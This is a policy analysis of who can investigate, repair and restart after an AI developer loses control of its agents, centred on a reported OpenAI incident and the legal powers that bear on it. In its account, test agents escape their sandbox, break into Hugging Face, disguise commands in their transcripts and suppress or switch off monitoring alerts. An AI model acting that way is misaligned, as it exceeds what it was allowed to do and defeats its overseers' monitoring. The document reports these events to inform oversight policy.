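As of December 2026, the clearest legal route to appointing a receiver at a large AI developer is a California consumer protection law that long predates frontier AI. The newer AI statutes mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report the worst incidents. The European Commission can go further and take a model off the European market, but it can't replace a developer's managers.

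The table compares the main powers. Some of them need a judge's approval or the company's agreement to a settlement.

| Source of power | Demand facts | Order a repair | Halt activity | Impose a monitor | Replace managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Reports of the worst incidents and summaries of catastrophic risk | No | No | No | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Reports of the worst incidents, within 72 hours | No | No | No | No |
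| EU AI Act | Yes, including access to models | Yes | Sales in the EU | Independent experts can test a model; a monitor only if the company offers one | No |
| California's unfair-competition and nuisance laws | Yes, by subpoena | Yes, through a court | Yes, through a court | Possibly, through a court or settlement | Possibly, through a receiver |
| OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California | Regular meetings and "timely information" | Only OpenAI's own safety committee | Only OpenAI's own safety committee | No | No |
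| Federal Trade Commission Act | Yes | Through a court or settlement | Through a court | Usually by settlement | Through a receiver, mostly in fraud cases |
| Federal criminal law | Yes, by subpoena | Usually by settlement | Usually by settlement | Usually by settlement | No |

### Why California's AI law missed the intrusion

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists four main duties. Developers must publish a safety framework, post a report before they offer a new frontier model to others, send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk, and report critical safety incidents. The assessments and incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which has no power under SB 53 to order a repair or a halt. The attorney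 general can sue a large developer that breaks the rules, but BillTrack50 (2025) puts the maximum civil penalty at $1 million, which is trivial for a frontier developer.

An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down completely, and let the attorney general ask a court for an injunction. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes the bill as a stricter version of the law Newsom signed a year later.

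KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains why OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face intrusion. Under SB 53, a developer must report a loss of control only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm. The law sets the threshold for catastrophic harm at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The agents stole passwords and private code but hurt nobody. KQED adds that the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running.

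This exclusion covers only tests designed to get a model to deceive its own developer in order to evade controls or monitoring. OpenAI used ExploitGym to measure hacking, and some of the agents disguised their commands in the transcripts, so California could argue that OpenAI had deception to report. But the state would also have to show that the deception revealed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, which OpenAI would surely dispute.

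Even if SB 53 had applied to the Hugging Face intrusion, the public would not have learned of it sooner. The law gives developers 15 days to report most critical incidents, and those reports go to the state in confidence. OpenAI announced the intrusion two days after its own alert. A reporting duty would have been more useful for the German wiki, which OpenAI kept quiet about for weeks, but SB 53 would not have applied there either because nobody was injured.

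Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told KQED that he still thinks SB 53 is strong but doesn't consider the work finished. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, compared OpenAI unfavourably with Taylor Farms, which withdrew its lettuce while the Food and Drug Administration was investigating a disease outbreak, before anyone had confirmed that the lettuce was to blame. If the company had refused, the agency could have ordered a recall under some conditions, but SB 53 gives no official a similar power over an AI model.

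SB 53 does penalise a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the company writes the framework. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), a review by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI now has two frameworks. The older Preparedness Framework covers models in internal use and includes a promise to stop developing a model that reaches a critical level of capability. In May 2026 OpenAI published a weaker document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with SB 53 and the European rules. It leaves out the promise to stop and largely covers models that outsiders can use. SB 53's penalties apply to this newer document, so OpenAI could break some of its most important safety promises without risking a fine under the law.

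New York's RAISE Act will not add much when it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature voted to forbid developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after lawmakers agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version drops the ban. Developers will have 72 hours to report a critical incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the largest developers. But the amended act largely borrows California's definitions, so developers might not have to report another intrusion like the one in July to New York.

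### Europe can stop sales

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the intrusion. It can demand documents from companies that sell such models in the European Union. It can also test the models or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a company that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

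The act does not mention corporate monitors, but a developer could probably offer to accept one. The Commission may hold talks with the developer before it demands measures, and it can make the developer's promises binding. In merger cases, it already uses independent trustees to check whether companies keep their promises. A developer that badly wanted to keep selling its model might agree to something similar.

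Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents to the Commission. The act's Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to compliance, sets deadlines ranging from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to health, property or the environment. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving its model. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would fit this category much better than anything in SB 53. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

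However, the act does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Most of the agents in the attack ran on the research model, which was not on sale. The Commission might have been able to demand a report because GPT-5.6 Sol, which was on sale, also took part. But its strongest threat, withdrawal from the market, would have had no effect on the research model.

### California's case against OpenAI

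On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. The state is suing under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance.

The Unfair Competition Law bans unfair, unlawful and fraudulent business practices. Under it, the state accuses OpenAI of using a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, while assuring the public that it monitored them closely. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports that the state also alleges OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework. This claim may give the framework some of the legal force it lacks under SB 53. OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the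 July evaluations, which helps the state's case.

A public nuisance is something that harms or endangers a community or a large number of people, such as a factory that poisons a river. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports Bonta's argument that OpenAI's practices could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The remedy for a nuisance is abatement, an order to remove the danger or pay for its removal.

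OpenAI will probably reply that there is nothing left to abate, because it has shut down the models involved and moved its riskiest tests offline. The state therefore has to show a continuing danger, and it relies heavily on incidents beyond Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that agents reached foreign government databases containing sensitive health information. EconoTimes' *California Seeks Injunction Over Alleged OpenAI Agent Breaches* (2026) adds that, according to the state, agents uploaded thousands of packages to RubyGems, a public code library, in May and June. RubyGems stopped new registrations for several days in May and removed more than 500 packages.

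The count of eighty incidents is alarming, but it is a poor measure of severity. A single incident might be an agent posting a picture to an image-hosting site or the whole attack on Hugging Face. The state would have a stronger case for a continuing nuisance if it could show serious incidents after OpenAI tightened its controls in August. It might be able to use OpenAI's October disclosure, reported by Boone, that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off.

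No court has tested these allegations, and at least one detail in the complaint looks doubtful. Bonta writes that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control from Hugging Face, but OpenAI's technical report describes an alert on its own network, after which its staff contacted Hugging Face.

### Did OpenAI stonewall?

Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, which his office announced in September (Lecher, 2026, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*). Headwaters Wire dates one subpoena to 30 September. The state says the material OpenAI handed over included "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). The state also asked for details of every incident OpenAI knew about and alleges that OpenAI refused.

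Large companies often hand over documents in stages and argue about the scope of a subpoena, so seven weeks without full compliance might not be unusual. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to. If the figure of 80 incidents came from OpenAI, as Bonta alleges, the company must also have given the state something new. But a developer that had already searched its own records could presumably have produced a list of the serious cases.

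OpenAI was much more open with METR and Redwood Research than with the attorney general. The difference makes some sense, because the reviewers had agreed not to examine OpenAI's management and couldn't fine anyone, while the attorney general could do both. A company can share a lot with friendly researchers and still withhold the records that would show whether its managers were negligent.

The lawsuit may uncover more than the investigation did. The state can now demand documents and question managers under oath, and a judge can punish OpenAI if it refuses. Someone may have to explain who approved the 7 July restart and what they knew about the message board. However, the parties could agree to keep this evidence confidential, or settle before most of it comes out.

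Pusateri also complained that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab had identified. This is partly true, since Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed intrusions by their models. But Not For Private Gain calls OpenAI's case arguably the most serious in scope, sophistication and impact, and a prosecutor or attorney general normally starts with the worst case. The complaint is a better argument against the remedy than against the suit, because an order against one company would leave its rivals free to run the same tests.

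### What the state wants and what the judge could do

According to the complaint's title, California wants abatement of the nuisance, an injunction, civil penalties and "other equitable relief". The injunction would force OpenAI to change how it develops and tests models. Boone reports that Bonta also wants the company to give up any profits from the practices he considers risky. The civil penalty is $2,500 per violation, and Headwaters Wire says it would apply to each defendant separately.

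The penalty depends on what counts as a violation. If the judge counted 80 incidents and held both OpenAI entities responsible for each, they would owe $400,000. If the judge instead counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face, the total would be $88 million. OpenAI could afford even that, so the injunction probably matters more.

Boone, Lecher, Johnson, EconoTimes and Headwaters Wire do not mention a request for a receiver or monitor. "Other equitable relief" is a standard phrase that leaves the state some room to ask for more later, but it is not evidence that Bonta wants to take control of OpenAI.

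Section 17203 of California's Business and Professions Code lets a court make whatever orders are necessary to prevent unfair competition, "including the appointment of a receiver" (Justia, *2023 California Code*, 2023). Counsel Stack's *California § 17203* (2026) has the same wording and dates the last amendment to 2004. On its face, this could allow a court to appoint a receiver to take over OpenAI's testing and stop the company from breaking the law again.

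A more specific rule may limit the use of receivers in cases that the attorney general brings on behalf of the people of California. Before appointing one, according to the provision in the legal database Counsel Stack, the judge must find a reasonable probability that the state will prove the defendant obtained property unlawfully. The judge must also find that a receiver would help preserve, operate or recover that property so the court can return it to its owners.

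These conditions suit a fraudster holding customers' money much better than a developer with unsafe tests. Bonta could argue that OpenAI made money by cutting corners on safety, but it would be hard to show which of its property came from the July evaluations. The state might instead argue that section 17203 gives the court a separate power to appoint a receiver to prevent harm. OpenAI would reply that the specific rule limits the general one, and the wording allows both readings.

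A court could also appoint a receiver under nuisance law, though perhaps with a much smaller job. In 2017, a California appeal court upheld an order for three companies to pay for removing lead paint from older homes, and told the trial judge to hold a hearing on appointing a receiver to manage the cleanup fund. The companies would have kept their own managers. A judge could do something similar after an AI failure, with a fund to help small websites repair damage caused by AI agents and protect themselves.

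Even if the court can replace OpenAI's managers, it would probably try milder measures first, as the judges did in the prison cases. An injunction could require OpenAI to test its containment before each restart or to let an independent expert approve the results. A settlement could add a monitor, and OpenAI might prefer that to a trial. None of this will happen quickly unless the state asks for a temporary order and persuades the judge that waiting would be dangerous.

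### The agreement OpenAI had already signed

California negotiated safety promises from OpenAI a year before suing it. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. Attorney General Bonta could therefore have challenged OpenAI's plan to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. In the California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed that October, he agreed not to object. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, secured similar conditions, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

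The most relevant promises concern the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board. The committee must have an effective right of approval over the company's safety and security actions. It can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models", even if the company's own risk thresholds would permit the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, can attend all meetings of the company's board but cannot be a member. On safety and security issues, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' interests.

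Formally, the committee has something close to the power to approve a restart. The agreement refers to its oversight of model "development and deployment", which should include internal tests, but its explicit power to halt covers only releases. Not For Private Gain complains that OpenAI has never explained publicly what it counts as a safety and security decision. So it is unclear whether the managers who restarted the evaluations on 7 July needed the committee's approval.

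The committee has used some of its powers. Kolter testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman that it had formally asked for two model releases to be postponed, that its requests for information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. This is more encouraging than what was known at the time of the agreement, when SecurityWeek reported that Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release. But Kolter also told reporters that the agreement largely confirmed powers the committee already had, so California may have mainly preserved an existing safeguard.

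The members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has any staff dedicated to overseeing the company. The agreement required one more director, besides Kolter, to sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI Report Card, a campaign website, reports that OpenAI met this condition on 9 September 2026 by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. That left nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sitting on the company's board.

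The agreement gives the state itself much weaker powers. OpenAI must make senior managers available to meet Bonta's office every quarter and provide "timely information" about its operations. The state can hire experts at OpenAI's expense, but only to review major corporate changes, such as a sale of control or a move out of California. It has no similar right to send in engineers after a safety failure. If OpenAI broke the agreement, Bonta could go to the same San Francisco court that is hearing his lawsuit, but he would be asking the judge to make OpenAI's own committee work properly.

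Charity law might allow a more drastic step, which is removing the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit. California courts can remove a California charity's directors for dishonesty or gross abuse of their authority if the state's attorney general asks. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, so he might need Delaware's help. Since the nonprofit appoints the company's directors, replacing its board could indirectly change who runs OpenAI. Removal would require proof of much worse behaviour than a badly judged restart.

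### Other states and Washington

The attorneys general who asked OpenAI to preserve its records have made it riskier for the company to destroy evidence, but they would need subpoenas to see those records. Boone counts at least eight states that were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, including children. Most states can seek injunctions under their own consumer protection laws, so several courts could give OpenAI different instructions. The company might then prefer a single monitor acceptable to all the states.

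The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can demand internal documents in its probe of OpenAI. It has also used settlements to put outsiders into technology companies. In 2019, for example, Facebook agreed to let an independent assessor check its privacy programme every two years. Federal judges have often appointed receivers at the FTC's request, mostly in fraud cases. The FTC would find it harder to justify a receiver at OpenAI, a working business that nobody has accused of hiding its assets.

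Federal prosecutors would need a plausible crime before they could negotiate a monitor. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, told KQED that if a foreign state had done what OpenAI's agents did, people would call it cyber-espionage and probably a violation of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. But the act mainly punishes people who break into computers knowingly or intentionally, so carelessness alone would probably not be enough. OpenAI's staff told the agents to hack a test program, but no evidence has emerged so far that anyone at the company wanted them to attack Hugging Face.

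A Senate committee can uncover facts by subpoenaing records and questioning executives in public. According to Johnson, METR has already testified to Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain those models. But a committee can't order a company to hire a monitor or stop testing. It can only embarrass the company, refer evidence to prosecutors or propose a new law.

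The federal government has other ways to influence developers, including export controls and the terms of its contracts. These are better suited to controlling who gets a model than how a company tests it. A self-regulatory scheme would leave decisions about testing to the company's managers.

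## What do AI incident-response proposals leave to the developer?

Because current law leaves most remediation to the developer, researchers and members of Congress have proposed new rules for serious failures. Most of these proposals would have an outsider handle part of the containment or investigation. The developer would nearly always make the repair, and would usually also test it and decide when to resume, often because the proposals don't assign these tasks to anyone else.

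The developer-led approach goes back to 2023, when O'Brien and colleagues adapted the cybersecurity industry's response process to frontier AI. In one of their hypothetical cases, journalists discover that people are using a company's model to destabilise a small country's government. The head of the company's security team alerts a senior executive, the team limits how often most customers can use the model, and the company informs government agencies. It lifts the limit several months later. The company needs no outside approval for any of these steps. O'Brien and colleagues thought outsiders might need to play a significant part in following up some incidents, such as severe ones likely to recur in other companies' models.

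### Independent researchers as investigators

METR would leave record-keeping to developers but would prefer that independent researchers lead the investigations. It published its proposal on 28 July 2026, according to METR's *Updates* (2026), a week after OpenAI admitted the intrusion. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* explains that companies would keep systematic records of cases in which agents violated people's intentions, and investigate the worst ones in depth. If independent researchers did not lead those investigations, they would review them thoroughly. METR's survey of four large developers in May had already documented 44 incidents.

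The researchers would first establish which models took part, what safeguards were running, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, and assess whether the developer's planned countermeasures would reliably remove it. Few other proposals include an outside opinion on the repair.

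METR suggests giving investigators access to the models, staff and training data. For the most thorough investigations, it also suggests ablation tests, in which researchers leave out part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. These tests would be expensive for a large model, and the developer would probably have to supply the computers. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner.

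METR's own review of the Hugging Face attack was much narrower than its proposal. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) reports that METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for the review on 29 July, the day after METR published the proposal. The review left out OpenAI's repair plan, so it could not address METR's question about whether the countermeasures would work.

In the autumn METR came closer to testing a repair. One of its employees and one from Redwood Research spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents, and found several new weaknesses. METR published this work on 22 October, the day before OpenAI resumed the training it had paused. A repair needs this kind of test, but METR had no power to keep the training paused until OpenAI fixed the weaknesses.

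Under METR's proposal, developers would keep control of containment, repair and restart. The proposal focuses mainly on the models' motives and training, so investigators could interview staff but might never ask why a manager had ignored a warning.

### A government agency that gives orders

*AIs' threat to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) would give much more of the work to the government. It borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to write a "national security case", a structured argument, backed by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk to national security, such as the risk of a large cyberattack. Any later event that weakened a claim in the argument would count as an incident, and the developer would have to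 report it to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it.

This definition covers near misses without requiring anyone to guess how much harm might have followed. Ortega wrote it for released models but notes that developers could also write such cases for models they use internally. If OpenAI had written one claiming that its agents could not get out of their test environment, the alert of 27 June would have contradicted that claim. The agency would have heard about it by the next day, almost two weeks before the agents took any secrets from Hugging Face.

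A developer could get around the rule by claiming very little. Ortega tentatively proposes that the agency review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.

After an incident, the agency would coordinate any emergency containment. It could then demand the developer's records and enough access to the model to find the cause, and order every developer with the same weakness to make changes. In Ortega's worked example, a criminal uses a model to write convincing fake emails to staff at an electricity company. The developer blocks the criminal and phones the agency six hours after discovering the attack, and the agency warns the company. Once the danger has passed, about three weeks after the first report, the agency investigates how the criminal got around the model's safety filter, then requires all developers to test their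 future models against similar tricks.

The agency would write those tests, but the developers would run them. Nobody in the example checks whether the original model is now safe or decides whether people may keep using it. Ortega also leaves open whether a government agency could find the technical staff for such an investigation. Finding such staff was one of the main problems during the BP oil spill.

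*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) covers much worse emergencies, in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Under its framework, responsibility depends on scale. The developer handles anything it can stop within a single site. Governments step in when stopping the system means restricting networks or computing more widely, and the most drastic measures need approval at the highest political level.

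Gruetzemacher wants emergency measures against a hostile system to stay in place until someone has confirmed that the threat is gone. The framework does not specify who should confirm this, since it largely leaves out how to detect and verify such incidents. The Hugging Face intrusion would probably have remained OpenAI's responsibility, because the company could switch off its agents once it knew what they were doing.

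### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed plan in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Any company that trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations would have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Larger developers would also need an independent audit every year. The very largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed verification organisation to assess them continuously.

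OpenAI would probably have had to report the July intrusion under this bill. Unlike California's SB 53, the bill covers a loss of control in which nobody is hurt. But the Commerce Department, which would receive the reports, would get no power to demand documents or question staff, so it would have to rely on what the developer chose to tell it.

The bill would also let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding in writing that it poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A company that disobeys could be fined up to $10 million per day for each violation. Unlike the European Commission's sales restrictions, this power would cover an unreleased research model. But the threshold is high, roughly the same as SB 53's for catastrophic harm. The agents that broke into Hugging Face caused no harm on that scale, so the secretary would have had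 to argue that such harm was imminent.

The rules for ending an emergency order are a bigger weakness. Under the FRONTIER Act, a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the secretary would have to lift the order once the risk had passed. To renew it, the secretary would need a new finding of danger, and the government would carry the burden of proof at the hearing. At the Davis-Besse reactor, the company had to prove it was ready to restart. Under the Act, a developer could wait for the order to expire without showing anyone that its repair worked, while the government, with no power to investigate, tried to prove that the danger continued.

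The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act discussion draft* (2026), an earlier and broader proposal, came closer to requiring a check on repairs. Licensed outside bodies would assess, among other things, whether a developer's "mitigation of detected risks" was adequate. Obernolte and the cosponsors built the FRONTIER Act from the core of this draft. Since the largest developers would hire their own verification organisations, these organisations could have the same conflict of interest as bankruptcy directors. The bill partly addresses this by requiring GAO to report every year on whether the auditors remain independent of the companies they audit.

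The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) describes a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Homeland Security Department order emergency action after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Developers would have to keep the ability to slow down, suspend or shut down their models. The bill is hard to reconcile with the FRONTIER Act, which would make the commerce secretary the only federal official who could restrict a model on grounds of catastrophic risk. If Congress passed both without resolving this conflict, officials might spend the first hours of an emergency arguing about who was in charge.

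Neither bill looks close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in mid-September that none of those eleven bills had reached the House floor. In early December House Democrats were planning to investigate AI companies and push for new rules, while Republicans complained that the government was not enforcing existing laws (Johnson, 2026, *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*). Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

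### An accident board for AI

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a permanent federal agency, can investigate a plane crash in the United States without an invitation from the manufacturer. It can go to the site, read flight and maintenance records and interview staff. It publishes the probable cause and recommends changes, but it does not decide who is legally to blame, carry out repairs or write safety rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules, sometimes slowly. Ortega gives the example of tougher requirements for co-pilots after a Colgan Air crash. The crash was in 2009, and the FAA issued the new rule in 2013.

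Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) argues for an AI regulator that could investigate and compel companies to hand over evidence. It cites Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who said the public would be furious if an aircraft manufacturer limited a crash investigation the way OpenAI limited METR's.

The NTSB still uses the manufacturer's knowledge by letting companies join an investigation as "parties", whose engineers help establish the facts under the board's direction. Their lawyers cannot take part, and the board writes its own conclusions. The board can also punish a party that misbehaves. During the Alaska Airlines door plug investigation, Boeing gave reporters information that was not yet public, and the NTSB cut off its access to the board's investigative material. By contrast, OpenAI controlled the access of METR's reviewers.

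The United States briefly had something similar for computer security. The Cyber Safety Review Board, set up in 2022, investigated how Chinese hackers had broken into email accounts hosted by Microsoft. In its 2024 report, the board assessed Microsoft's management as well as its technology, and found the company's security culture inadequate. But the board could not subpoena evidence, and no statute protected it from being shut down. The Department of Homeland Security dissolved it in January 2025, while it was investigating the hacking of American phone companies.

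Some members of Congress now want to create a board by law, which would make it harder to abolish. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes Senator Ed Markey's proposal for a federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and failures of oversight at companies like OpenAI. In November a bipartisan group proposed a board to review cyber and AI incidents (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*).

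A board like this would investigate the developer's managers, which is the task the developer is worst placed to do itself. The developer would keep the other tasks. This division works reasonably well in aviation because the FAA can ground an aircraft and decide when it flies again. It grounded the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months after the second crash. No American agency has that power over AI models, so an AI board would have to rely on the developer to follow its recommendations.

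### Could insurers check the repair?

An insurer that covers a developer's liabilities loses money if a bad repair leads to another accident, so it has good reason to test the repair. It can charge more or refuse cover if the results are poor. If the law required developers to carry insurance, a refusal would work much like a regulator withholding permission to restart.

Insurers have successfully done this kind of work before. In the nineteenth century, when steam boilers often exploded, Hartford Steam Boiler sent its own inspectors to examine the boilers it insured. Insurers also paid for the early work of Underwriters Laboratories, which began testing electrical equipment for fire risk in the 1890s. But boilers exploded often enough for an insurer to learn which ones were dangerous, and the insurer could afford to pay for the damage.

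Frontier AI differs on both counts. Insurers have few serious failures from which to calculate a price, and the next model may behave unlike the last one. An insurer also cares only about losses it has to pay. Near misses cost it nothing, and victims such as Hugging Face may decide not to sue. Its loss from a catastrophe stops at the policy limit, so it has no financial reason to care whether the damage is twice that limit or a thousand times as much.

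If one American nuclear reactor has a very expensive accident, all the operators must contribute to the compensation, so each has a reason to care about the others' safety. Frontier developers could set up a similar pool and inspect one another after a failure. The inspectors would understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer, but they would also work for competitors, and the developer under inspection would want to hide its trade secrets from them.

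Insurance seems best suited to fairly common, moderately expensive failures, such as a customer-service agent that keeps giving wrong refunds. After a loss-of-control incident, it could help pay the victims, but it would be a poor substitute for an independent test.

### Secrets, silence and political misuse

Developers have good reason to worry that outside investigators might leak their secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its keys to publicly available models and later probed its public systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A government board that held several developers' secrets would be a far more attractive target. Investigators can reduce the risk by working on the developer's premises and leaving the data there, as METR did at OpenAI.

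Under voluntary agreements, the developer usually also decides which details are too sensitive to publish. A board created by law could instead hear the developer's objections and then make the decision itself.

If every report triggers an investigation, developers may report less or avoid looking for problems. Aviation has dealt with this partly by limiting how people can use safety information. American law keeps the NTSB's conclusions out of lawsuits for damages. NASA, rather than the FAA, collects confidential reports of near misses, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that licenses them. Pilots who promptly report an honest mistake can usually avoid a penalty.

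That protection covers individuals, and extending it to AI companies would be risky. A developer could ignore a warning for weeks, then report it just before the news came out and claim immunity. Protecting engineers who speak up seems safer. The FRONTIER Act would let members of the public, and therefore employees, report incidents in confidence. But it omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections, so an engineer who used this channel might still lose their job.

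Very few people can do these investigations. METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, which should help, but it is also evaluating new models, testing monitoring systems and reviewing companies' risk reports. The NTSB's party system is probably the most realistic answer, because it would let the developer's engineers do much of the technical work while a smaller independent team decides what to examine and writes the conclusions.

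The most serious objection to emergency powers is that a government might use them against companies it dislikes. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to two models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The administration also asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to approved partners. Members of Congress in both parties strongly criticized the controls on Anthropic.

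However, the administration did this without any new law. Under the FRONTIER Act, restricting a frontier model over catastrophic risk would require a written finding, a prompt hearing and an end date. Even the president could not restrict a model over that risk in any other way. Officials could still try to avoid these limits by giving a different reason for the restriction. Separating the investigators from the people who can switch off a model would also reduce the danger, because an accident board would have less to threaten a company with.

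### Who would make sure the repair works?

The table shows who would lead each task under the main proposals. A dash means the proposal does not clearly assign the task.

| Proposal | Containment | Investigation | Repair | Verification | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment corrections | Developer | Developer, with outside help in some severe cases | Developer | — | Developer |
| METR's proposal | — | Independent researchers lead or review | Developer | Researchers judge the planned countermeasures | — |
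| National security regime | Government agency coordinates | Government agency | Developers, under the agency's orders | Developers run tests that the agency wrote | — |
| Loss-of-control framework | Developer at a single site, otherwise governments | — | — | — | — |
| FRONTIER Act | Developer, unless the commerce secretary orders a halt | Developer | Developer | Licensed bodies assess the largest developers | Developer, once any order ends |
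| Accident board | — | Board | Company | — | — |

The table has no column for compensation because none of the proposals has a clear plan for it. The FRONTIER Act's fines would go to the government, and victims would still have to sue for compensation.

Several proposals touch on verification, but none clearly requires an outsider to test the finished repair. METR's researchers would judge the developer's plan, which might look sensible and still fail. A reviewer who did not know about the message board could easily have approved OpenAI's first repair in July, which lasted less than two days. Ortega's tests would mainly protect against the same fault in future models. The licensed bodies in the FRONTIER Act would be well placed to test a repair, but their job is to assess the company's overall safety arrangements.

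Congress could fix much of this fairly cheaply. It could require a verification organisation to try to reproduce the failure before an emergency order ended, and require the model to stay off until the developer passed that test. The five or so largest developers would already have such an organisation on contract. After a serious failure, the commerce secretary could choose a different one so that the developer did not pick its own examiner.

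If the developer could not or would not do the repair, arranging for someone else to do it would be harder. A fine of $10 million a day might persuade a rich company to cooperate but would have little effect on one that was already collapsing. To take over the work, as the EPA can at a toxic-waste site, the government would need people on call who could work on the developer's model, and money to pay them before it recovered the cost. The FRONTIER Act would create an under secretary of commerce to run the whole system, but it sets aside no money for the office.

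## When should control pass to an outsider, and when should it return?

After a serious failure, someone has to decide whether to keep trusting the developer. If officials decide case by case, with the company's lawyers present, they may well put the decision off. A trigger settles part of the decision in advance by specifying a fact that moves a task from the developer to an outsider once someone independent has established it.

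### Four possible triggers

Fault is the most familiar trigger, and courts usually look for it before they appoint a trustee to run a bankrupt company. But proving fault takes months and often requires the investigation that the trigger is supposed to start. Fault is also a poor guide to who will do the repair well. A careless developer may employ the only engineers who understand its model, and even a careful developer may not know why its agents misbehaved. The Superfund test is whether a polluter will clean up properly and promptly, regardless of blame. This seems right for AI too, where fault should mainly decide who pays.

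A failed repair is better evidence, because it shows that the developer misjudged its own work. It can also come to light quickly, as it did within two days at OpenAI in July. This trigger only works if the developer formally states when the repair is finished and what it should prevent. OpenAI closed the hole its agents had used, but they got out through others. That repair succeeded if the stated aim was to close the hole, but failed if it was to keep agents off the internet. The main drawback of this trigger is that somebody has to suffer a second failure first, which may be much worse than the original.

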